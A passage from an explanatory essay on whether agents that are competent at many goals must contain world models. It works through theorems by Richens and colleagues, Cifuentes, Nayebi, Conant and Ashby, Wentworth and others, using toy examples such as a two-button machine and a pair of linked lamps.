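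A suitable fixed sequence of presses exists in every environment the theorem covers. Random pressing completes the trials with probability 1, so almost every sequence it could generate must also complete them with probability 1. The original argument for deterministic agents, which allows any failure rate below 1, therefore also works when states are hidden. Cifuentes does not state this extension, but it follows from his proof.

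### Succeeding without knowing it

Theorem 3 implies that even if every state looks the same to the agent, an observer can calculate all 18 of the machine's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, though the agent has never seen the result of a press. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to the wording of the goals, which refer to the true states. Whether "at most three openings" is more likely than "more than three" depends on p, regardless of what the agent can see. The agent may also achieve a goal without knowing it. For example, if it is told to open a machine that has no display, it will succeed by pressing at random but never find out when it did.

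It is harder to say where such an agent could get its information. Suppose two machines have no display, one with p = 0.3 and the other with p = 0.8. With ten trials and k = 5, "at most k openings" has a 95 per cent chance on the first machine and a 3 per cent chance on the second. An agent that receives no other signal has the same blank record on both machines, so it cannot make the right choice on both. Someone would have to tell it p or which of its attempts succeeded, and learning which attempts succeeded is itself a way of observing the hidden states. Theorem 3 shows what a competent agent's policy must contain, but not that an agent could become competent through experience.

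Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose every step reduces the value of success by 10 per cent, a jam takes ten presses to clear, and an open machine takes one press to close. Each opening then multiplies the value by 0.9 and each jam by about 0.35. An optimal agent weighs openings against jams in the ratio 0.3 × 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.35, so on long counting goals it behaves as if p were about 0.53. This distortion would also affect an agent that could see its state perfectly, but an observer who knew the delays could correct for it. When the agent cannot see its state, the delays also depend on how well it can work out which state it is in.

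### Goals about observations

The theorem also fails if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. Cifuentes's counterexample is again the environment in which all states look alike. Whether the agent meets a goal about observations then depends only on its actions, so the best policy is the same for all transition probabilities and reveals none of them. He leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

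The machine with a lamp is one such case. Suppose the agent presses red and then green in each trial. Red always leaves the machine idle, so the lamp lights with probability 0.3 on each trial, and we could learn that number from counting goals about how often it lights.

They would not reveal what happens inside the machine. Suppose a second machine has two hidden forms of the idle state, ready and unready. Each time a press leaves the machine idle, it is ready with probability 0.3 and unready with probability 0.7. Green always opens a ready machine and always jams an unready one. For any sequence of presses, every sequence of lamp signals is equally likely in both machines, so no goal about observations could distinguish them. But their transition probabilities are quite different, because the machine's state determines the effect of green in the second machine and not in the first.

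Nayebi says the general obstacle to recovering hidden dynamics is that different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour. Competence therefore does not determine the true transition probabilities without further assumptions. This is compatible with Theorem 3 because Cifuentes's goals name the hidden states. The goal "Press green when the machine is ready, and then open it" has a best possible chance of success of 1, but nobody could express it in terms of the lamp.

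When goals concern only observations, an observer can therefore recover at most a model that predicts observations. For the machine with a lamp, such a model would give the chance that the lamp lights after any series of presses, given everything the agent has seen so far.

### Bets on what the agent will see

Nayebi studies this kind of model with *tests*. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a hit. The agent predicts whether there will be a hit, and the environment then carries out the actions either way. As with counting goals, a low average shortfall means that when one outcome is clearly more likely, the agent can seldom predict the other. He calls this a minimal notion of a predictive model. The conclusion is modest, because the agent's only task is to predict.

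Even optimal bets may not reveal the size of a probability. In Nayebi's counterexample, a hidden initial state determines everything the agent will see. With probability r the agent sees 0 forever, and otherwise it sees 1 forever. An optimal agent makes the same bet on every test whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. Repeated trials solved this problem in earlier sections, but they aren't possible here because the outcome is settled once, at the start.

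Nayebi's remedy is a lottery with known odds, which has the same role as the numbered wheel described earlier. The agent chooses between betting on a hit and taking a lottery ticket, and the examiner repeats the question with K different lotteries spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The observer estimates the chance of a hit by averaging the agent's probability of choosing the hit over all K lotteries. If the agent's average shortfall is δ̄, then

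average squared error ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average shortfall of 1 per cent, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. More lotteries would lower this limit only to about 0.14, because the first term does not depend on K. With a single lottery, the limit is at least 0.5, which is no better than guessing one half every time.

This procedure estimates one prediction at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule for updating predictions after each action and observation, provided that a finite list of tests determines all other predictions by a linear formula. The observer then needs the agent's bets after as many different histories as there are tests in the list. Nayebi expects this to be practical only in restricted settings that can be reset.

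### Restarting the environment

Resets could also restore the repeated trials that are lost when states are hidden. In Nayebi's counterexample, each restart would draw the hidden state afresh. The chance of meeting a goal such as "see 0 in at most seven of ten episodes" would then depend on whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, without the need for a lottery.

Goyal and Yadav develop this approach for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use resets to regenerate histories so that an observer can probe the agent repeatedly. They conclude that an agent can be optimal on a "sufficiently rich" class of goals only if its policy contains, at least implicitly, a model that predicts what the agent will observe. The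 abstract does not specify this class and states its result for optimal agents, so it does not settle how far either condition can be relaxed.

Regenerating a history exactly can take many attempts. Suppose an observer wants to know what an agent expects after ten trials in which the machine opened on three particular occasions. If the machine opens with probability p = 0.3 on each trial, that sequence occurs about once in 450 attempts. A particular sequence of twenty trials with six openings occurs about once in 200,000 attempts.

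Repeating a history exactly is often unnecessary, because many histories leave the agent in the same position. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* explains this with the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history so far.

Two histories with the same belief state lead to the same predictions, so Goyal and Yadav accept any history whose belief state is close to the target. They report that this adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples.

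Resets are rarely perfect in practice either. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations*, notes that returning a simulator to an earlier point requires sampling its hidden variables from the belief state, which often can't be done exactly. For the machine with a hidden ready state, a faithful reset to "idle" would have to put it in the ready state three times in ten.

### What the agent must remember

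The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for prediction and control. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes from this that memory is theoretically necessary. That conclusion needs further argument, because a summary of the history can be sufficient for good decisions without being necessary. Cifuentes's random presser achieves the best possible chance of success on every counting goal, and it only has to remember that it has already made its first press.

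Nayebi gives a condition under which memory is necessary. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, and one bet is clearly better in each case. An agent that keeps no record of the difference must bet the same way after both histories, so it loses heavily on at least one.

In the machine with a lamp, for example, the green button might light the lamp nine times in ten when the machine is idle and never when it is jammed. If the lamp is dark, the machine is idle if the last press was red and jammed if it was green. An agent that remembers only "dark" falls short of the best possible success by at least 44 per cent, averaged over these two histories.

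With the original p of 0.3, the same test requires no memory. The lamp will probably stay dark after either history, so always betting on "dark" is optimal. The agent would need to distinguish the histories if it instead had to choose between betting that the lamp will light and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of winning. The lamp's chance of lighting is 30 per cent after one history and 0 after the other, so the better choice depends on the history. How much an agent must remember therefore depends on the choices it faces as well as the environment.

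An agent judged by its average performance also loses little by ignoring a distinction that its tasks rarely test. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) instead counts the states an agent must keep distinct to guarantee that it continues a task correctly. This is a worst-case measure, so a necessary distinction counts however rarely it matters.

The agent may need only a short memory. On the machine with a lamp, it can identify the state from the last button it pressed and the lamp's signals before and after the press. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study policies of this type, which use a fixed window of recent actions and observations and treat each possible window as a state. In general, a window only approximates the full history, because important information may lie further back.

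Nayebi's argument also limits how differently two competent agents can organise their memories. Suppose both agents' average shortfall approaches zero, the tests cover every distinction that matters for a confident bet, and neither agent stores any other distinctions. Then the two memories must separate the same histories, although they may label them differently. The last condition is strong, because real agents probably store a good deal that their tasks never require.

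Some losses remain whatever the agent remembers. If two states fit the same history and require different actions, any choice is wrong in one of them. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) characterises when this happens and measures the unavoidable loss relative to an agent that sees the full state. An examiner who used that agent as the standard would assign a high failure rate even to an agent that made the best possible use of its observations. The counting goals about true states avoid this problem, because an agent acting at random does as well on them as one that sees everything.

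## What does a narrower agent's model leave out?

The narrowest possible agent has a single goal. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that even this agent needs a model. This is the "good regulator" theorem mentioned at the start.

### One goal

Conant and Ashby define a regulator as anything that acts on a system to keep an outcome steady. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

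The theorem states that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Every action that a successful regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always bringing about whichever of the two is more common overall. Varying the action therefore serves no purpose, and Conant and Ashby call successful regulators that vary it "unnecessarily complex". The simplest ones follow a function that assigns one action to each state, and this function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

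A constant function also assigns one action to each state. In the two-button machine, red leads to idle from all three states. If the goal is for the machine to be idle at the next step, an agent that always presses red succeeds every time. The entropy is zero, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the agent is a model of the machine. But it could press red without looking at the display, and would do the same whatever the value of p. Richens and colleagues make the same objection and don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a world model.

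Low entropy is also a poor measure of success for most purposes. In a discussion of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, one reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only some of the time, so the outcome varies and has higher entropy than if the regulator did nothing and the streets were always full of rubbish.

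### Many later purposes

Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility and has information arrive in two rounds, so that the agent has to remember something. After the first round, the agent decides what to keep, and it can't go back to the original data. In the second round, the agent learns which of many possible "games" it has to play, and it then acts on what it kept.

For example, suppose the agent watches nine green presses in the idle state without knowing p, and every value of p is equally likely beforehand. There are 512 possible records of the results. The agent writes a note, loses the record, and then has to bet on the tenth press. If the bet is always a straight choice between "open" and "jammed", it needs only two possible notes, one for four openings or fewer and one for five or more.

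Now suppose the agent may instead have to choose between betting on an opening and taking a lottery ticket, whose chance of winning could be anything. After k openings in nine presses, the chance that the next press opens the machine is (k + 1)/11. This is 27 per cent after two openings and 36 per cent after three, so if the ticket has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the agent should take it after two openings but bet on an opening after three. For any two counts, there is some ticket for which the best choice differs, so the agent needs ten different notes, one for each possible number of openings, but it never needs to record their order.

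Wentworth proves the general version. Suppose that whenever two sets of first-round data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the optimal play differs in at least one later game. Then an agent that plays every game optimally while storing as little as possible must store exactly those probabilities, in some encoding.

Requiring the agent to store as little as possible only removes surplus information. An agent with unlimited memory could store all 512 records separately, and anyone who read its memory could still calculate the probabilities. The variety of later games forces the agent to keep the probabilities. The theorem also indicates that an agent with fewer purposes can drop any distinction that doesn't affect its choices in any game it might have to play.

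### One room of a building

The proofs about goals have the same limitation. They recover one transition at a time, so an agent's competence at counting goals about one transition implies nothing about whether it models any other.

For example, a robot might move around a large building, with its location as the state. When it pushes the sticky kitchen door, it gets through to the pantry with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays in the kitchen. When it pulls the attic hatch, it gets onto the roof with probability q. If the robot is optimal at every counting goal about the kitchen door with up to 100 trials, its choices reveal the 0.8 to within about 0.01.

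An observer cannot learn q from how the robot pursues the kitchen goals. After making the right first choice, the robot can move at random until it happens to be back in the kitchen pushing the door, as in Cifuentes's proof for agents that cannot see the state. It does not need to know the way back. This policy gives it the best possible chance of success both in a building where q is 0.01 and in one where q is 0.99, so an observer could not use the policy to tell the two buildings apart.

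The kitchen goals determine a little more than the 0.8 chance that a push reaches the pantry. The probabilities of all the results of a push add up to 1, so the chance of not reaching the pantry must be 0.2.

Goals that involve both rooms would reveal more. Suppose the robot can choose between getting through the kitchen door three times in a row and reaching the roof on its first pull of the hatch. The kitchen option succeeds with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so an optimal choice shows whether q is above or below 0.512. A robot that has only had to do well at kitchen goals may choose wrongly, however good it is at them.

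### Rare events

Even for the transitions that its goals test, an agent may leave out rare outcomes. Take an outcome with a small probability p, and a counting goal in which the agent bets either that it will never happen in n trials or that it will happen at least once. "Never" is the better bet as long as

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ ½, which means p ≤ 1 − 2^(−1/n) ≈ 0.69/n

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 50 trials the limit is 1.4 per cent. For any p below this, "at most k times" is also the better bet for every larger k. An agent that treats the outcome as impossible is therefore optimal at every counting goal about it with up to 50 trials.

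An agent that is allowed to fail more often can ignore larger probabilities. The table gives the largest probability that a deterministic agent could treat as zero on all counting goals while staying within its allowed failure rate. These values follow from the same inequality that bounds the switching point in Theorem 1.

| Failure rate δ | Up to 50 trials | Up to 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
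| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 0.99 | 8.8% | 0.46% |

Richens and colleagues note that the relative error in a recovered probability can be very large when the probability is small. They conclude that agents with short horizons or a positive failure rate need only fairly sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

Such an omission can matter a great deal later. An accident with a 1 per cent chance per trial happens at least once in 50 trials about 40 per cent of the time, so an agent that bets against it usually wins. Over 1,000 trials the accident is almost certain. Because a counting goal specifies only how often an event happens, and not how serious it is, the agent's model can leave out a catastrophe as easily as a harmless event of the same probability.

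The 1.4 per cent limit applies to agents competent only at counting goals about one transition. A broader agent may need to know p more precisely, even at a much smaller depth. Suppose the environment also contains a fair coin, and the agent can choose between trying for the rare outcome in a single trial and trying for seven heads in a row. The chance of seven heads is 0.78 per cent, so an optimal agent must know whether p is above or below that figure. This goal has depth 15, while a counting goal with 50 trials has depth 101. The papers do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions. As with other goals of small width, the extra precision comes from a task that even the best agent would usually fail.

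### Many models that work equally well

A designer may want an agent's model to leave things out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited memory should use it for the parts of the environment that affect its plans. They then ask which models would be equally useful for planning.

Many planning methods work by giving each state a score and repeatedly updating it. The new score of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the average score of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In symbols, for a policy π and a scoring function v,

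new score of s = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s') ]

where the average is over the actions a that π might take in s and the next states s' that might follow. This is the *Bellman update*. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these updates gets the same results from either model.

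To see what such models can disagree about, compare the original two-button machine with a more forgiving version. The two machines differ only in what happens after a green press in the idle state:

| Machine | Opens | Jams | Stays idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Forgiving | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Suppose the reward is always zero and the only scoring function gives 1 to "open" and 0 to the other states. The average score after a green press is 0.3 on both machines, so they are value equivalent for every policy. A function that gives 1 to "jammed" distinguishes the machines, because their average scores are then 0.7 and 0.35.

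A complete description of the machine's transitions takes 12 numbers, two for each of the six combinations of state and button. If the policies cover both buttons in every state, the function that scores "open" fixes six of these numbers and the function that scores "jammed" fixes the other six. Grimm and colleagues prove a general limit on how many numbers can stay unfixed, which falls as the sets of policies and functions grow. Once the sets are rich enough, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also show that adding a function has no effect if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. An agent could therefore take on many more tasks without needing a fuller model, if the new tasks only recombine the scores it already uses.

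The two machines are just as hard to tell apart from an agent's behaviour when its goals specify only how often, or in what order, trials open the machine. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.3 on both machines, and an agent does best after its first press by pressing green when the machine is idle and red when it is jammed. The same policy is therefore optimal on both machines for all of these goals, whatever their depth or width. An agent could believe that every failed press jams the machine, when half of the failures leave it idle, and the mistake would never show in its behaviour on these goals.

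One goal about jams is enough to expose it. Let the agent choose between these:

- press green now, and then jam the machine at the next trial;
- press red now, and then not jam it at the next trial.

An optimal agent presses green on the original machine, where the chance of a jam is 70 per cent, and red on the forgiving one, where the chance is 35 per cent.

An agent's choices sometimes reveal less about its model than its predicted chances of success would. If an agent starts from idle and must open the machine within three presses, its best chance of success is 0.51 on the original machine and about 0.55 on the forgiving one. A model that predicted these chances correctly would have to distinguish the two machines. But the best button in each state is still the same on both, so an observer who sees only the button presses can't tell whether the agent's model distinguishes them.

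In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) weaken the requirement so that the model need only predict the correct long-run value of each policy, meaning the total discounted reward it would earn. Many models can do this even for every possible policy, and Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy according to any of these models is also the best in the real environment. If part of the state never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, the model can let it change in any way. The researchers argue that this helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that plays games by planning with a learned model. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper limit on the model's error in predicting long-run values.

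These guarantees hold for the reward used to build the model. If a new task rewards the agent for something in the background, a model that ignored the background may be useless. A wider range of goals is more likely to expose such gaps, because each new goal can depend on a part of the state that earlier goals did not.

### When the environment changes

An agent can pursue every goal optimally in a fixed environment and still not know what would happen if someone altered that environment. Richens and colleagues explain this with two variables, one of which causes the other within a single time step. The following example has the same structure.

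Suppose each button press sets two lamps. Both are on 40 per cent of the time, both are off 40 per cent of the time, and each is on alone 10 per cent of the time. Two kinds of wiring would produce these figures. The left lamp could come on half the time and control the right lamp, which copies its state 80 per cent of the time. Or the right lamp could come on half the time and control the left in the same way.

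Both kinds of wiring give the same transition probabilities, which are all an agent needs to plan for any goal. An optimal agent could therefore behave identically in both cases, even if it were competent at every composite goal of every depth.

Now suppose a technician forces the left lamp on. If the left lamp controls the right, the right lamp comes on with probability 0.8. If the right lamp controls the left, forcing the left lamp on doesn't affect the right, which is still on with probability 0.5. An agent needs to know which lamp controls the other to choose correctly between betting that the right lamp is on and taking a ticket that wins with probability 0.65.

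Transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they give the effects of the agent's own actions, but they don't specify how variables affect one another within a time step. Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to determine exactly how much causal knowledge a goal-competent agent must have.

### Why adaptable agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it does well under enough changes of this kind. They describe the environment as a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent sees some variables and makes one decision, for which it receives a utility.

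The changes in their theorem are *local interventions*. Each one alters a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, such as forcing a lamp on or reversing its state. An experimenter can mix interventions, applying one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which mixture applies but cannot practise under it. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor has to make good decisions without first experimenting on the patients, and so must know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

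If the agent is optimal under every mixture, its decisions determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence its utility, directly or indirectly. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- each variable has a finite number of values, and the set of variables includes every common cause;
- the agent's decision does not affect the variables that influence its utility;
- no single policy is best for every probability distribution over the variables.

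The result also excludes some finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but not its average, so it would have no effect on the best decision.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the right lamp will be on, and 0 otherwise. With probability q, the experimenter forces the left lamp on, and the rest of the time forces the right lamp off. If the left lamp controls the right, the right lamp is on with probability 0.8q. An optimal agent predicts "off" until 0.8q reaches one half, at q = 0.625, and "on" after that. An observer who finds this switch can calculate the unknown probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the right lamp controls the left, the right lamp is on with probability 0.5q, so the agent predicts "off" for every q below 1. The observer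 can therefore also tell which lamp controls the other.

The value q, which the experimenter knows, serves the same purpose as the numbered wheel in the earlier example of one-step choices. It can also take any value between 0 and 1, so the experimenter can work out the probability exactly from an optimal agent's decisions, which isn't possible from its choices on counting goals.

For agents that are not optimal, Richens and Everitt limit the *regret*, which is the best possible expected utility minus the agent's. This is an absolute shortfall, unlike the relative failure rate in the theorems about goals. If the regret can be up to 0.05, the agent may change its prediction anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate of the 0.8 could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. In this example, the possible error is roughly proportional to the regret when the regret is small, and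 Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general. They also prove, conversely, that an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can choose policies whose regret is proportional to the model's error.

Weak causes can disappear from the recovered model. Suppose forcing the left lamp on raised the right lamp's chance of being on only from 0.50 to 0.52. An agent that ignored the left lamp would lose at most 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.05, so an observer could miss the arrow between the lamps.

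The range of changes matters in the same way as the range of goals. The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. Their proof also does not cover agents that change the state they are trying to control, as the agent with the two-button machine does. They expect the result to extend to such agents.

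Richens and colleagues combine this theorem with their own and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. The lamp example supports this when both agents need to know about the same variables, since a causal model also gives the ordinary probabilities, but they don't determine the causal model. However, the 2024 theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. If the right lamp controls the left and the agent's utility depends only on predicting the right lamp, the agent can adapt perfectly to every intervention without knowing how often the left lamp comes on. An agent competent at every counting goal in the fixed environment would have to know this frequency at least approximately, though it might know nothing about the wiring.

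## Is a model that can be calculated from the policy one the agent has?

Richens and colleagues titled their paper *General agents contain world models*. Getting from the theorem to that title takes an inference:

1. If an agent is competent at the right goals, its policy fixes each transition probability to within a known error.
2. A simple procedure, the same for every such agent and environment, calculates the estimate from the policy.
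3. Therefore the agent contains a model of its environment.

The proof establishes both premises, but the conclusion follows only on some readings of "contains".

The first premise depends on the agent's competence as well as its choices, because the estimate calculated from those choices is accurate only if the agent is competent. Suppose an agent with ten trials presses red for k = 0, 1 and 2 and green from k = 3 onwards. The procedure estimates p as 0.3, whichever machine the agent is attached to. If p were really 0.8, the estimate would be wrong, and the agent would fail at several of the goals almost every time.

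### Present, usable or used

To say that an agent contains a model could mean only that the information is *present*, so that someone who knows the agent is competent can calculate p from its choices. It could mean that the agent holds the model in *usable* form, so that some part of the agent can supply p, or predictions based on p, for more than one purpose. Or it could mean that the agent *uses* the model to choose, so that altering the stored value would alter which button it presses. A model can be usable without being used, just as a driver who knows the way by heart may keep a good map in the car and never open it.

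Richens and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the policy. They say the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or any other particular purpose, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Elsewhere they write, more strongly, that such an agent "must have learned" an accurate model, but their proof takes the policy as given and does not cover how the agent acquired it.

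Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask whether brain activity represents something. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists the criteria they generally use. Activity is *sensitive* to a feature if it varies with that feature, and *invariant* to a second feature if it doesn't vary with that one. It is *functional* if it causes behaviour. An optimal agent's first presses on the counting goals for p meet the first two criteria, since they vary with p and with no other transition probability. But those presses are the behaviour itself, so to show functionality, a researcher would have to find something inside the agent that causes them.

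*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) reports that neuroscientists are themselves very uncertain about which findings count as evidence of representation.

### An agent that looks up its answers

An agent could consist of a table. It would find the entry for its goal and the history so far, and press the button listed there.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used a table of this kind to argue that being able to behave intelligently is not enough to make something intelligent. His machine stores every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and types its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits the programmers with all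 the intelligence it shows. His argument does not settle whether such a machine contains a model, because something can contain a model without being intelligent, as an atlas does.

A table for the two-button machine can be small if it only has to cover the counting goals in the proof. With ten trials there are 180 such goals, so the table needs 180 entries for the first press, plus 18 to steer the machine through the trials. If the entries are right, the agent is optimal at all 180 goals, and an observer can estimate all 18 transition probabilities from its choices.

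For the goals about p, the ten first presses are three reds followed by seven greens. Dividing three by ten gives an estimate of 0.3 for p, so the table contains the information, but the agent cannot use it for anything else. Suppose the agent has to choose between opening the machine on the next trial and failing to open it on each of the next two. Anyone who knows that an optimal agent switched at k = 3 can work out that p is between about 0.26 and 0.355, and therefore that two failures are more likely than one opening. The table has no entry for this goal, and the agent cannot combine the old entries to make one.

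If someone calculated the entries in the table, they certainly needed a model, and perhaps the model belongs to them. But a table could also come about by accident. Block notes that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. If someone chose the 180 first presses by tossing a coin, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 10⁵⁴. The theorem would still apply to a table that was right by luck. Its conclusion that the information is present would hold, but the claim that the agent "must have learned" a model would be false, because nobody had learned anything.

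The observer's procedure cannot be the source of the number. Richens and colleagues stress that it takes only the policy as input, whereas when researchers train a decoder on a network's internal activity, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or the decoder. Given a competent agent on a machine with p = 0.8, the same procedure would return 0.8. But the procedure does supply the interpretation. It groups the ten goals, puts them in order, finds the switch and divides by the number of trials, and the table agent does none of this.

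Richens and colleagues also argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the agent's policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations across many goals taken together, but not necessarily of the activations on any one occasion. When k is 3, the table agent consults a single entry, "green", which shows only that p is at most about 0.355. A neural network could likewise produce the right press for each goal without computing p.

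*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. We can also identify the small table by its behaviour, because it fails on any goal not on its list. A table with an entry for every goal would not fail this way, but it would be enormous.

### What limits on storage would change

Block considers the objection that his machine is too big to exist. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A table for the two-button machine that covered every width-2 goal of depth 21 would need at least 4 × 10⁹⁵ entries, also more than the usual estimates of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

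Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The same reply works against the claim that competence logically requires a usable model, but it has less force against a claim about agents that people could actually build. Block also discusses a proposal to count a system as intelligent only if it avoids an explosive search. He answers that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on the system's internal processing. Similarly, excluding large tables by limiting storage adds an assumption about the agent's internals that the 2025 theorem does not make.

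The added assumption would help a good deal. In the width-2 goals for one transition, the agent chooses between r openings in a row and s failures in a row, with r and s each between 1 and 10. A table covering these goals needs 100 entries. But an optimal agent presses green exactly when r/s ≤ α, where α = log(1 − p)/log p, and the 100 fractions take only 63 different values. Apart from ties, its answers must therefore form one of 64 patterns, which six bits can identify. For runs of up to 100, the table grows to 10,000 entries, but 13 bits are still enough. An agent without room for the table could instead store a number that places p in a narrow range and a rule for turning that number into answers.

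Instead of p, the agent could store α, which is 0.296 when p is 0.3, and compare it with r/s. It would then be optimal at all of these goals, for runs of any length, without computing the chance that the next green press opens the machine. An observer who knows the formula can convert 0.296 into 0.3, but the agent may have no way to do so.

If the agent also had to handle counting goals and comparisons between different transitions, it would need more and more of these special-purpose numbers. It could instead store one probability for each transition and use some arithmetic to handle all of these goals. Limited storage combined with a wide range of goals is therefore a good reason to expect the agent to have a usable model, though it doesn't prove that the agent has one. The model need not be a separate component. Zhu describes how a system can unify world modelling and policy learning through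 conditional prediction.

The compact form also makes adapting easier. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* contrasts look-up tables, whose whole policy is set during training and never changes, with idealised agents that model their environment and adapt. If a repair raised p from 0.3 to 0.8, 86 of the table's 100 answers would have to change, but an agent that calculated its answers from p would only need to update p. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover this difference, because it assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same.

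A theorem that needs fewer goals assumes less competence, so it is a stronger result about what information is present in the policy. But a short list of goals is easy to memorise. An earlier section showed that 11 width-2 goals are enough to estimate p to within 0.05, and an agent can get all of them right by storing 11 answers. Competence at so few goals is poor evidence that the agent could use p for anything else.

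### Does the assumption already contain the conclusion?

Another objection applies even to the modest claim that the information is present. With ten trials, an optimal agent chooses "at most 3 openings" over "more than 3 openings" if p is below 0.355. For "at most 2" and "more than 2", the threshold is 0.259. An agent that is optimal at all ten goals has in effect correctly answered ten questions about whether p is below a given threshold. Assuming that the agent is optimal therefore comes close to assuming that it has the answers, so it is unsurprising that an observer can work out p from them.

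A remark by Cifuentes about his proof for hidden states supports this objection. In that proof, the agent presses buttons at random after its first press. He writes that the only "reasoning" comes at the first step, and that the goals are completely independent of the world except for the one transition probability. Two people could therefore share the agent's job and be optimal at every counting goal. A clerk who has read the machine's specification but never touched it could choose the first button, which amounts to answering a question about p, and someone who knew nothing about the machine could press buttons at random from then on.

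The theorem is still not trivial, because it takes a proof to show that no way of steering the machine can do better than the binomial odds, and that the estimate remains accurate when the agent fails much more often than it needs to. The result for myopic agents also shows that an agent can be perfectly competent in some ways without revealing any transition probability.

The premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion in some sense, so what matters is whether someone who doubted the conclusion would have reason to accept the premises. Brooks, who thought that robots could do without models, could reject these premises, because his robots wander, explore and avoid obstacles without having to judge whether three or fewer collisions in the next ten attempts are more likely than four or more.

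### General agents and ordinary tasks

A defender of the theorem can argue that a truly general agent has to handle these goals too, since an agent that failed at them would be less general than one that succeeded. The proof also needs very few of them. Richens and colleagues regard them as simple either-or navigation tasks, and suggest that an animal might have to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because a failure could kill it. They think this could explain why animals acquired world models.

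This defence works if "general" means competent at every composite goal up to some depth, as it does in the theorem. People more often call an agent general if it does well at most of the tasks they care about. Such an agent might never have to make a close comparison between two counts.

In an example from the 2025 paper, a maintenance robot can deal with a faulty machine either by carrying out a fixed sequence of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. Suppose the repair has five steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.95, so the whole repair succeeds with probability 0.77. If the robot has a 50 per cent chance of finding an engineer, it should attempt the repair. But it should do the same whenever each step's chance of success is above 0.87. An observer who sees the robot choose the repair can therefore infer that each step has at least that chance of success,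 but only if the observer already knows that the steps are equally reliable and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. Without this knowledge, the observer learns only that the repair is at least as likely to succeed as the search.

Many such tasks would provide many inequalities. If engineers were easy to find on some days and hard to find on others, the robot's choices could narrow the range considerably. An agent competent at ordinary tasks must therefore have enough information to make the closest comparisons those tasks require, which may be much less than a full set of transition probabilities.

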